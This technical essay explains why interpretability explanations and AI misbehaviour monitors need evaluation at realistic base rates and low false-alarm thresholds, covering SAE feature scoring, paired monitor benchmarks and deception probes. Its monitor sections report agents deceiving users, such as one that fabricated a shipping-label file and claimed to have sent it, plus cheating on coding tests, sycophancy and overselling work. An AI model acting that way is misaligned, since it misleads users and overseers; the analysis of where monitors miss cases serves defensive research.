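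The explainer model receives only excerpts in which the feature fires. Apart from the unmarked tokens in those excerpts, its input has no examples of similar text where the feature stays inactive, so its explanation can easily be too broad. Paulo and colleagues found that showing the explainer only the strongest activations produced concise explanations that missed many weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range of activations covered more cases, but some of the explanations were too broad to be useful.

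### Four ways to score an explanation

Human raters judge whether an explanation fits the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron or feature. These inputs are all positives, so the base rate is 100%. An explanation as broad as "text" would get a perfect score for a language model feature.

In simulation, a language model reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations over all tokens. Bills and colleagues calculated it on a top-and-random sample, which combines the passages where the feature activates most strongly with passages chosen at random.

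In detection, a scorer model uses the explanation to predict whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. To compare ways of writing explanations, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature, with the active ones spread evenly over the range of activation strengths.

Fuzzing is similar to detection but tests individual tokens. Each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens match the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, stores the results of many fuzzing runs. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that a stored run for GPT-2 has 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones. A scorer that always answered "yes" on that run would be 80% accurate.

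| Score | What the rater or scorer decides | Typical sample | Share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | Whether the explanation fits the input | Strongest activations only | 100% |
| Simulation | How active the feature is on each token | Half top passages, half random | About 50% of passages |
| Detection | Whether the feature fires in the passage | 100 active, 100 inactive | 50% |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens fit the explanation | 20 active, 5 inactive | 80% |

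Paulo and colleagues estimate that an SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages of ordinary text. At that rate, a random sample of 100 passages would include none where the feature is active at least 99% of the time. Much larger samples would be expensive, since scoring 100,000 features on even 100 passages each with Llama 70B would cost about $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by simulation.

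Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well the explanations of 81 features described particular passages. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). But the rating scale had no option for an explanation that also fits text on which the feature is inactive, so the ratings can't show which score best catches over-broad explanations.

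### Correcting a half-and-half test

Suppose a detection test has 100 active and 100 inactive passages. A scorer using the explanation labels 90 of the active passages and 10 of the inactive ones as active. Recall, precision and accuracy are all 90%, and the false positive rate is 10%.

If the feature is active on 0.1% of ordinary passages, one million passages contain 1,000 active ones, and the scorer accepts 900 of them. It also accepts 10% of the 999,000 inactive ones, or 99,900. Precision is 900 / 100,800, or about 0.9%, and F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.02. If the feature is active on only 0.01% of passages, precision is below 0.1%.

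For at least half of the accepted passages to be active, the false positive rate would have to be 0.09% or lower. A test with 100 inactive passages can't measure a rate that low, because it would produce only 0.09 false alarms on average.

Even the corrected precision may be unfair to the explanation, because some of the false alarms come from the scorer model's own mistakes.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

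Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether metrics can distinguish a correct explanation from one that is too broad or too narrow. In their framework, a metric compares two lists of numbers, one giving the neuron's activation on each input and the other indicating whether the explanation's concept is present in that input. They fitted 19 existing evaluation methods into this framework.

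Precision and recall swap meanings depending on whether the neuron's activation or the concept's presence counts as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activation as the truth and the concept as the prediction. An explanation's recall is then the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, and its precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the neuron. Researchers who treat the neuron as a detector of the concept use the two terms the other way round. Human rating of top activations therefore measures recall in the first convention and precision in the second.

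The paper's introductory example is a neuron that fires on pets. The test set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, while "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. The correct explanation, "pet", ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" on precision, but only "pet" gets a perfect score on intersection over union (IoU).

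The two tests generalize this example. Both randomly damage the correct concept labels for a neuron. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which mimics an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positives has about doubled, which mimics an explanation that is too broad. A reliable metric should give the damaged labels a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001.

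The two tests used real neurons from eight vision and language settings, and simulated neurons that fire exactly when their concept is present, at frequencies from 49.9% down to 0.01%. A metric passed if its score fell more than 90% of the time in each test, for both real and simulated neurons.

Among the 18 metrics, the "inverse" ones treat the concept as the truth and the activation as the prediction. Spearman correlation compares ranks, and cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means. MAD is the difference in mean activation between inputs with and without the concept. WPMI, or weighted pointwise mutual information, scores a concept higher if it is likely on activating inputs and lower if it is common across all inputs.

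The two middle columns show how often the score fell for real neurons. The last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons with known concepts.

| Metric | Labels removed | Labels added | Passes | AUPRC on known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes | 0.814 |
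| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes | 0.814 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | No | 0.809 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No | 0.804 |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline | 0.800 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No | 0.798 |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No | 0.765 |
| Inverse AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% | No | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No | 0.722 |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | No | 0.695 |
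| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline | 0.690 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | No | 0.661 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | No | 0.342 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | No | 0.085 |

Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU passed both tests. Accuracy and Spearman correlation failed both because they depend mostly on the many inputs where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. Recall, balanced accuracy and AUROC often failed to penalise overly broad explanations. Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUROC and MAD had the same problem with overly narrow ones. WPMI passed only with some settings, and inverse AUPRC failed only when half of the simulated inputs contained the concept.

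In the experiment on known concepts, many of the neurons came from the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. Nearly all pairs are incorrect, so they summarised each metric's results with AUPRC. The five metrics that had passed the label tests had the five highest AUPRC scores.

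However, the two experiments agree only loosely. F1 scored 0.814, hardly more than precision at 0.804, even though precision failed the missing-labels test badly. This is probably because F1 requires a cut-off for when a neuron counts as active, which discards information that correlation keeps. Sampling had the clearest effect in the table. The same correlation formula scored 0.877 on ordinary samples and 0.661 on top-and-random samples.

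### Doubling the labels of a rare concept

A short calculation shows why so many metrics fail. Take a neuron that fires exactly when its concept is present, which happens in a share f of N inputs. The correct labels give fN true positives and no errors. Doubling the labels adds fN false positives, so that

TP = fN, FP = fN, FN = 0, TN = (1 − 2f)N

accuracy = (fN + (1 − 2f)N) / N = 1 − f

F1 = 2fN / (2fN + fN) = 2/3

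Suppose an explanation correctly marks every input where a concept is present, a fraction f of all inputs, and is then changed to also mark an equal number of inputs where the concept is absent. Accuracy falls by only f, which is tiny for a rare concept, while F1 falls from 1 to 2/3 however rare the concept is. Balanced accuracy falls by f / (2(1 − f)), about half as much as accuracy when f is small. Correlation falls from 1 to √((1 − 2f) / (2(1 − f))), or about 0.71 when f is small.

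| Concept frequency f | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.944 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.9995 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.99995 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Deleting half of the labels turns half of the true positives into misses. Accuracy then falls by f/2, and F1 again falls to 2/3.

The cut-off of 0.001 determines the frequency at which a metric starts to fail. In the simulations, doubling the labels lowered accuracy enough to meet the cut-off every time when f was 1% and never when f was 0.01%. At 0.1%, where the expected fall is exactly 0.001, it did so 48% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a definition without a fixed cut-off, under which a metric passes if its fall stays above some positive amount however rare the concept becomes. Accuracy also fails under that definition.

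### Why top-and-random correlation behaves like recall

In the label tests, each top-and-random sample had 25 inputs from the strongest 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. For a simulated neuron, extra labels can only land on inactive inputs, so they can only appear among the 25 random ones. Each random input has a probability f of carrying an extra label, and the probability that the sample contains at least one is

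1 − (1 − f)²⁵

The chance that a sample contains at least one extra label from the over-broad explanation is 92.8% for a concept with 10% frequency, 22% at 1% and 2.5% at 0.1%. If the sample contains none, the correct explanation and the over-broad one make identical predictions and get the same score. Simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues closely match these calculated values, with the score falling in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of trials.

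Deleting labels, by contrast, affects about half of the 25 top inputs, so the score falls every time. The correlation therefore has the same bias as recall: it falls when an explanation misses active inputs, but hardly ever when it wrongly covers inactive ones.

An evaluator who oversamples active inputs can correct the score by weighting the examples to match how often active and inactive inputs occur. But each random example then represents a very large number of inputs, so the corrected score can be noisy.

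A simulator can also score well on these samples without locating the active tokens. Chen examined 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's published data, on which GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160. Assigning every token its passage's true average activation would score 0.288, even though this doesn't distinguish between tokens in the same passage. A real simulator wouldn't have access to those averages. Chen recommends that researchers also report the correlation within passages, which predicting only the averages doesn't improve.

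### Limits of the label tests

A reliable metric must pass both tests, but passing them is not sufficient. Cosine similarity passed, yet it depends on a neuron's average activation, which has no bearing on what the neuron responds to. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of concept neurons, the AUPRC of cosine similarity on known concepts dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics did not change.

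Real explanations that are too broad usually cover related inputs, such as all dogs instead of one breed, rather than random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test on an image classifier, using real broader categories instead of random labels. The metrics that had passed before passed again, and most of the others still failed, though less severely. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons, compared with none when the extra labels were random, and AUROC fell for 52%, compared with 17%. Testing with random labels therefore overstates how often these two metrics fail to penalize broad explanations.

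The ranking on known concepts relies mostly on final-layer neurons, and neurons or SAE features in middle layers may behave differently. Both experiments also cover only explanations of what activates a neuron. They don't test whether an explanation predicts how changing the activation affects the model's output.

The extra labeling is another obstacle to following the advice. Measuring recall requires concept labels only for inputs that activate the neuron, while the metrics that passed also require labels for inactive inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining a human estimate of recall with an estimate of precision from generated examples.

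### High scores that did not hold up

Huang and colleagues (2023) had already combined two estimates in this way in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They re-examined the GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons and found relatively low F1 scores for explanations that had very high top-and-random correlations. To estimate precision, they generated texts that fitted an explanation and checked whether the neuron fired on them. Sampling directly from texts that contain the concept avoids the correction that a half-and-half test needs, but the estimate depends on how typical the generated texts are.

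*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) gives an example of the same problem. One feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicts activation on every "stop" is too broad, but it scored highly for interpretability under the method of Bills and colleagues. It has perfect recall because every top activation contains "stop", and random passages contain the word too rarely to reveal the explanation's low precision.

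A detection test could also easily miss the mistake. Suppose "stop" appears in one inactive passage in 1,000. A sample of 100 random inactive passages has a 90% chance of not containing the word, in which case a scorer that followed the explanation exactly would get every answer right. If the feature is active on 0.01% of passages, the explanation's true precision is only about 9%. Gao and colleagues warned that such failures get worse as features become sparser and more specific.

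### Rules that never read the explanation

Artificially balanced tests can also need a stronger baseline than a constant predictor. Chen studied 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features and found that most of the answers can be predicted from the number of marked tokens. The software marks only tokens with fairly strong activations in active passages, but it sets the number of marks in inactive passages from a count that includes weakly active tokens. Inactive passages therefore have more marks on average (3.6 against 1.9).

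A rule that only counts marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. Chen gave the rule the number of marks in each run's inactive passages, but a version that used only the unlabelled marks still reached 0.905. On a much smaller set of Gemma runs, the second version's advantage was too uncertain to establish.

The language models may not have used this shortcut. When Chen removed it by giving active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's balanced accuracy changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no clear evidence that the shortcuts change which features score best. A high fuzzing score on the original data is still weak evidence for an explanation, because a rule that ignores the explanation can score even higher.

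Swapping explanations between features tests more directly whether the simulating model uses them. Chen built passages in which the position of the active token gave no cue. On these passages, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an average simulation score of 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with swapped ones, so it was evidently using their content.

### Harder negatives

Many evaluations still draw their negatives at random. For example, *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for diagnosing the explanations of 16,384 SAE features. The tool's detection score and a related score based on text similarity compare active passages with randomly sampled inactive ones. As the "stop" example shows, random passages rarely test the boundary of a concept. A harder negative for that feature would be a passage that contains "stop" without "don't" or "can't".

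In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested each feature's explanation on up to 50 active passages, 50 random inactive ones and up to 50 harder negatives, in which the feature was inactive but a similar feature fired. One language model wrote the explanations, and another used them to predict which passages activated the feature. When Qwen wrote the explanations, the AUROC for randomly chosen features from ordinary SAEs, averaged over eight models, was 0.79 with random negatives and 0.68 with harder ones. When Mistral wrote them, the averages were 0.76 and 0.68.

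The harder negatives also changed some comparisons between SAEs. Delisle and Tan proposed removing the direction in which activations vary most before training an SAE. They compared explanations of the features whose removal damaged the model most. With Mistral as the explainer and random negatives, their method raised AUROC from 0.665 to 0.715 on GPT-2 and from 0.586 to 0.699 on Qwen-2.5-7B. With harder negatives, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.629 to 0.619 on GPT-2 and from 0.625 to 0.621 on Qwen-2.5-7B. When Qwen wrote the explanations, the method still raised AUROC with harder negatives.

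An AUROC calculated only on near misses understates how well an explanation works on ordinary text, so it is best to report separate AUROCs for near misses and ordinary text, as Delisle and Tan do.

An explanation can also be accurate without distinguishing its feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 hand-labelled features. About 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". A detection test scores each feature separately, so it can't reveal this overlap. McCann proposes comparing texts that activate only the explained feature with texts that activate only a similar one. An explanation that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5.

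McCann has not yet tried this scoring method with a language model. Some shared labels are harmless, because the 101 features came from two models and many layers, and features in different layers can respond to the same words. The proposal is most useful for telling apart features within one SAE.

A small sample can give a feature a misleading score, whatever kind of negatives researchers choose. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) redrew the examples in experiments on two language models and measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. For detection, the share was 18% on one model and 7% on the other. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another no more than expected by chance. Detection was still the most stable of the four scores overall, while fuzzing was unreliable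 even when only the wording of the explanation changed.

Averages over many features were much steadier, but the choices of text, examples, explainer and wording together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did. So a small difference between scores from two papers is poor evidence that one SAE is more interpretable than the other.

### Features that miss part of their concept

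A feature may fire only on examples of its concept and still miss many of them. Here the feature is the detector, so its recall is, among texts that contain the concept, the share on which it fires. Oikarinen and colleagues would call this share the explanation's precision.

One cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied in *A is for Absorption*. They looked for features that detect the first letter of a word, because the correct answers are known. A feature that seemed to detect words starting with S failed to fire on some of them, such as "short". The SAE had a separate feature for "short" that also carried the information that the word starts with S. Training favours this arrangement because it rewards the SAE for using few features at once, and here one active feature can replace two. Someone who looked only at the words that activated the general feature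 would see that they all start with S and would not notice the S words it missed.

Chanin and colleagues also compared SAEs with different levels of sparsity. When fewer features were active at once, the letter features tended to have higher precision and lower recall. The sparsity that gave the best F1 differed from letter to letter.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured recall without a written explanation. They gave 15 texts that activated a feature to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for 10 new ones with the same property. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They applied this method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B.

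Most features had high sensitivity, but a good interpretability score did not guarantee it. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Across all features, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was 0.24. If a feature for harmful requests had a sensitivity of 0.5, a monitor that relied on it would miss about half of the requests resembling those that activate it.

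Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the pattern. To check, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare texts with a feature's known activating examples, without telling them where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the known examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

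A standard detection test has trouble finding these features for the same reason that it accepts "stop" as an explanation of the "don't stop" feature. Its positives come from texts on which the feature fires, and its random negatives rarely contain the concept. The test also can't distinguish an overly broad explanation from a feature that misses part of its concept, because both produce texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature.

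Average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features. This comparison excluded the rarest features, because Tian and colleagues tested only features with at least 15 activating texts in two million tokens. They also dropped features that often stopped firing on shortened versions of those texts. The two filters removed 79% of the features in the SAEs with a million features.

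## Misbehaviour monitors at low false alarm rates

A misbehaviour monitor flags cases for a person or another program to examine. It may read the user's request, the model's answer, the log of an agent's actions, the reasoning a model writes before it answers (its chain of thought), or the model's activations. Some monitors are probes, and others are language models given the text and a description of what counts as misbehaviour.

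Some monitors output a score, so developers can choose how high it must be to raise an alarm. Others only answer yes or no, and their false positive rate is fixed unless developers rewrite the prompt or switch models. Researchers can still derive a score from these monitors. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* gives a language model two possible verdicts on a conversation and compares the probabilities it assigns to them. *PreAct-Bench*, which tests whether monitors can predict an agent's misbehaviour, asks the same question ten times in one experiment and counts the positive answers.

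### Why the benchmarks are half positive

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as yes-or-no monitors. Each model read a task and a response to it, and judged whether the response contained misbehaviour. The benchmark has 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, such as insecure code, agreement with a user's wrong answer, and cheating on a test. It pairs each one with a harmless response to the same or a closely matched task, so half of the 3,010 examples are positive.

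Pairing prevents a monitor from succeeding just by recognising the topic, as it could if all the bad responses were about hacking and all the good ones about cooking. A random sample would also contain hardly any positives, as with sparse features. The study of high-stakes conversations discarded examples from existing datasets until half of those remaining were high-stakes.

Recall and the false positive rate measured on a paired benchmark can apply in deployment, but only if the examples in each class resemble those seen in deployment. The harmless examples often don't resemble ordinary traffic. They come from situations that invite misbehaviour, so a monitor may raise more false alarms on them than on routine requests. Precision, accuracy and F1 have the same limitation, and they also change with the base rate.

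### Misses and false alarms in AutoMonitor-Bench

Yang and colleagues avoided that additional problem by reporting both the share of misbehaviour each monitor missed and the share of harmless responses it flagged. Across the 22 models, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed relatively little but had moderately higher false alarm rates, while two of the Llama models flagged harmless responses especially often.

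Even with a correlation of that size, the models can differ considerably in quality. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast balanced the two errors comparatively well, while many of the rest did worse on both errors than at least one other model.

Monitors prompted to quote evidence for every positive verdict missed fewer safety and permission violations but raised many more false alarms in that category. Yang and colleagues suggest that the instruction encourages monitors to read too much into text that is easy to quote. The instruction helped little with sycophancy and bias, where the evidence may be spread over a long chain of reasoning.

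They also tried to build a better monitor by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on subsets of 153,581 further examples. Training on insecure code cut the share of insecure code it missed from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But the same monitor missed 86% of the cases in which a model cheated on a coding task. Training on sycophantic answers produced a monitor that missed few cases in almost every category, but its false alarm rates were between 64% and 93%.

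A monitor that misses nothing but flags 64% of harmless responses would be almost useless in deployment, though its F1 of 0.76 on half-positive data might look respectable. If 1.8% of cases were positive, the measured rate at which coding agents severely oversell their work, about 3% of its flags would be correct. Even the insecure-code monitor, with a 3% false alarm rate and no misses, would have a precision of only 38% at that base rate.

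### F1 and precision in PreAct-Bench

In *PreAct-Bench*, the monitor reads only the early steps of an agent's work and must predict whether the agent will later do something unethical. This is harder than judging a finished response. For example, an agent handling university admissions might publish its criteria, adjust how much each one counts and discuss which applicants suit which professors. Each step looks legitimate, but together they could be preparation for admitting candidates chosen in advance.

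GPT-5-mini generated the benchmark's 1,000 paired trajectories, which cover academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. For each task, it wrote one version with a hidden unethical aim and one without. The researchers removed giveaway phrases such as "frame as" from the unethical versions and cut each one off before the first openly unethical step. Human annotators averaged an F1 of 0.907 on a sample of the trajectories, excluding those who scored below 0.3.

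Among the language models, Gemma3-27B had the highest F1, apart from GPT-5-mini, which had written the data. The researchers then recalculated precision for a base rate of 8% by applying Bayes' rule to each monitor's recall and false positive rate. The last column here repeats that calculation for 1.8%:

| Monitor | F1 on benchmark | Missed | Precision at 8% | Precision at 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
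| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.627 | 44.5% | 82.8% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.588 | 52.3% | 87.8% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.455 | 62.1% | 89.6% | 64% |

Gemma3-27B had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 because it caught more of the unethical trajectories. But its precision of 34.9% implies that it also flagged roughly 14% of the ethical ones, while GPT-5.4 flagged none. On balanced data, those false alarms lowered Gemma3-27B's F1 only a little. At a base rate of 8%, its F1 would be about 0.50 and GPT-5.4's about 0.82. The ranking therefore reverses because the base rate changes, not because precision is used in place of F1.

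GPT-5.4's perfect precision should be interpreted with caution, because a monitor whose actual false positive rate is 0.2% could easily raise no false alarms on a benchmark of this size. If that monitor had GPT-5.4's recall, its precision would be 97% at a base rate of 8% but only 26% at a base rate of 0.1%.

The researchers called a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of positives and had a precision of at least 70% at the 8% base rate. None of the seven monitors in the table met both conditions, though Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct came close. The 8% comes from users' queries, not from models' behaviour, and the last column shows how much the results depend on that choice.

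Monitors that did nothing useful also got misleadingly high F1 scores. Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, exactly what a monitor would score by flagging every trajectory in a benchmark where half are positive. Gemma3-4B scored between 0.664 and 0.668. Both ranked above the last three monitors in the table, each of which would have precision above 80% at the 8% base rate.

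This became more extreme when monitors read only the first 40% of the available steps. Most then flagged very little, and Gemma3-27B's F1 in the academic trajectories fell from 0.891 to 0.249. Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, which flagged nearly everything, still scored about 0.667, so a leaderboard sorted by F1 would have ranked it above every other open model, all the specialised safety classifiers and the activation probe.

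Whether reasoning helps a monitor can also depend on the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* reports that monitors usually performed worse when they reasoned before answering, and the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.727 to 0.627. Reasoning made that model miss more positives but cut its false positive rate from about 7% to 1%. At a base rate of 8%, reasoning would therefore raise its F1 from 0.54 to 0.66. The 30-billion-parameter model did worse with reasoning at both the benchmark's base rate and 8%, because it missed far more positives and its false positive rate was already below 1%.

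### High AUROC, few detections

If a monitor outputs scores, researchers can measure its recall at a strict threshold, which is often much lower than its AUROC would lead them to expect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the best probes had an average AUROC similar to that of medium-sized language models trained for the task, while using about a millionth of the computation. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. On balanced data, about 98% of the flags from either would be correct. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, 30% of the probe's flags and 36% of the language model's would be correct.

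Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found a larger gap when they tested deception probes. They gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning an online purchase, and added pressure, such as a conflicting order from someone in authority or a corrupted file. In one case, an agent couldn't forward a shipping label, so it wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and told the user it had sent the label. A language model judged whether each agent's report matched the record of its actions.

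The researchers then ran transcripts of Gemini agents through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. One probe was trained to detect falsification, meaning a false claim that the record contradicts. A combined monitor, which also covered concealment and evasive wording, raised an alarm whenever any of its three probes did.

| Monitor | Deceptive runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
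|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three types | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a 1% false alarm rate. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. These detection rates are rough because there were so few positives, but the steep rise shows that a small change in the permitted false alarm rate can greatly change the result.

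Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, fixed thresholds before looking at the test data, as a developer would have to do. Gao compared monitors that read text, monitors that read activations and joint monitors that used both. The four benchmarks had different targets:

- On Models Under Pressure, the monitor detects high-stakes inputs.
- On a benchmark called LASR, it predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model starts its answer.
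- On AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent will follow an attacker's instruction hidden in the output of a tool.
- On ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether an agent using a web browser will fail its task.

The thresholds were meant to keep the false positive rate below 5% or 10%. The figures in brackets are the actual rates on the test data.

| Benchmark and monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% threshold | Caught at 10% threshold |
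|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 10.5% (0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench, joint | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The mean-activation monitor on AgentDojo caught none of the 38 cases where the agent followed the attacker's instruction at least once. This can happen because AUROC gives little weight to a small group of high-scoring negatives. If 7.8% of the harmless attempts scored above every harmful one and the rest scored below them all, AUROC would be 0.922, but any threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch no harmful attempts.

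Part of this gap arises because the AUROC of 0.922 is calculated over individual attempts, while the detection rate is calculated over cases, each consisting of ten attempts at the same task. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts scored above the threshold, which forced the threshold up. The joint monitor's AUROC of 0.799 is calculated over cases, and that monitor caught one of the 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases and therefore labels the AgentDojo evidence insufficient. However, none of the AgentDojo monitors caught more than two cases at that threshold, so their detection rates would still have been low with two more positives.

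The results on Models Under Pressure may understate the monitor's performance. The threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% was so cautious that only 0.7% of harmless inputs triggered one, and a looser threshold would have caught more positives. On AgentDojo, the joint monitor's 10% threshold produced false alarms in 20% of test cases because the test data differed from the data used to set the threshold. On ST-WebAgentBench, there were too few independent negatives to set either threshold with the required confidence, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao warns against reporting this as a false positive rate of zero.

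AUROC can also understate an improvement. On Models Under Pressure, adding activations to a text monitor raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but detection at the 5% threshold rose from 37.8% to 64.2%. Someone choosing by AUROC might have decided not to add the activations.

On LASR, Gao retrained the activation monitor to perform well at false positive rates below 10%, using partial AUROC as the training target. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81.1% of refusals, up from 77.8%, and raised fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory test on data Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt aimed at the 5% threshold reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. The 10% result shows that the monitor with the highest AUROC isn't necessarily the best, but it doesn't establish a reliable way to train a better one.

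### What counts as one alarm

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a monitor that checks each step has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. The same problem arises when a probe checks every token of a text. If errors on different steps are independent, a false positive rate of 5% per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten steps and a 64% chance over twenty.

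Errors on different steps of a run tend to occur together, as they do with tokens. Gao notes that without an assumption about how errors are related, a 5% rate per step could give a rate anywhere from 5% to 50% for a ten-step run, so developers have to measure the rate on whole runs.

Precision depends just as strongly on whether the false positive rate is measured per session or per step. At a base rate of 1.8% per session, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate per session has a precision of 62%. If the 1% instead applies to steps, and each session has ten steps with one bad step in each bad session, about 9.6% of good sessions would trigger an alarm and only 15% of flagged sessions would contain misbehaviour. A developer who read "1% false positive rate" without checking the unit could expect four times the precision that reviewers would see.

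Checking many steps can also help detection. If a bad session contains five bad steps and the monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches at least one is 83%. Recall and the false positive rate both rise when they are measured over a larger unit, such as a session instead of a step, so a fair evaluation has to use the same unit for both.

AgentDecept reports its deception probes' recall for whole runs, but their false positive rate for single turns without deception. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If errors were independent across turns, a threshold with a 2% false positive rate per turn would raise a false alarm in 28% of honest runs of that length, and a 5% threshold would do so in 56%. The falsification probe caught every deceptive run at the 5% threshold.

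The actual rates were probably lower. The counts of positives and negatives suggest that the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole runs. If so, an honest run scores above a deceptive run in 2.1% of pairs. At the 2% threshold, 16 of the 37 deceptive runs went undetected, and any honest run that triggered an alarm must have scored above all 16. An AUROC of 0.979 would therefore limit the share of honest runs that triggered an alarm to about 5%. The false alarms must have been concentrated in a few runs, or the turns used to set the threshold differed from those in the test runs.

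Policy can also determine what counts as one unit. Gao grouped ten attempts into one AgentDojo case to represent a system that might retry a task. A system that tries once, or stops at the first alarm, would have different rates with the same monitor and need its own threshold.

### High precision when most cases are positive

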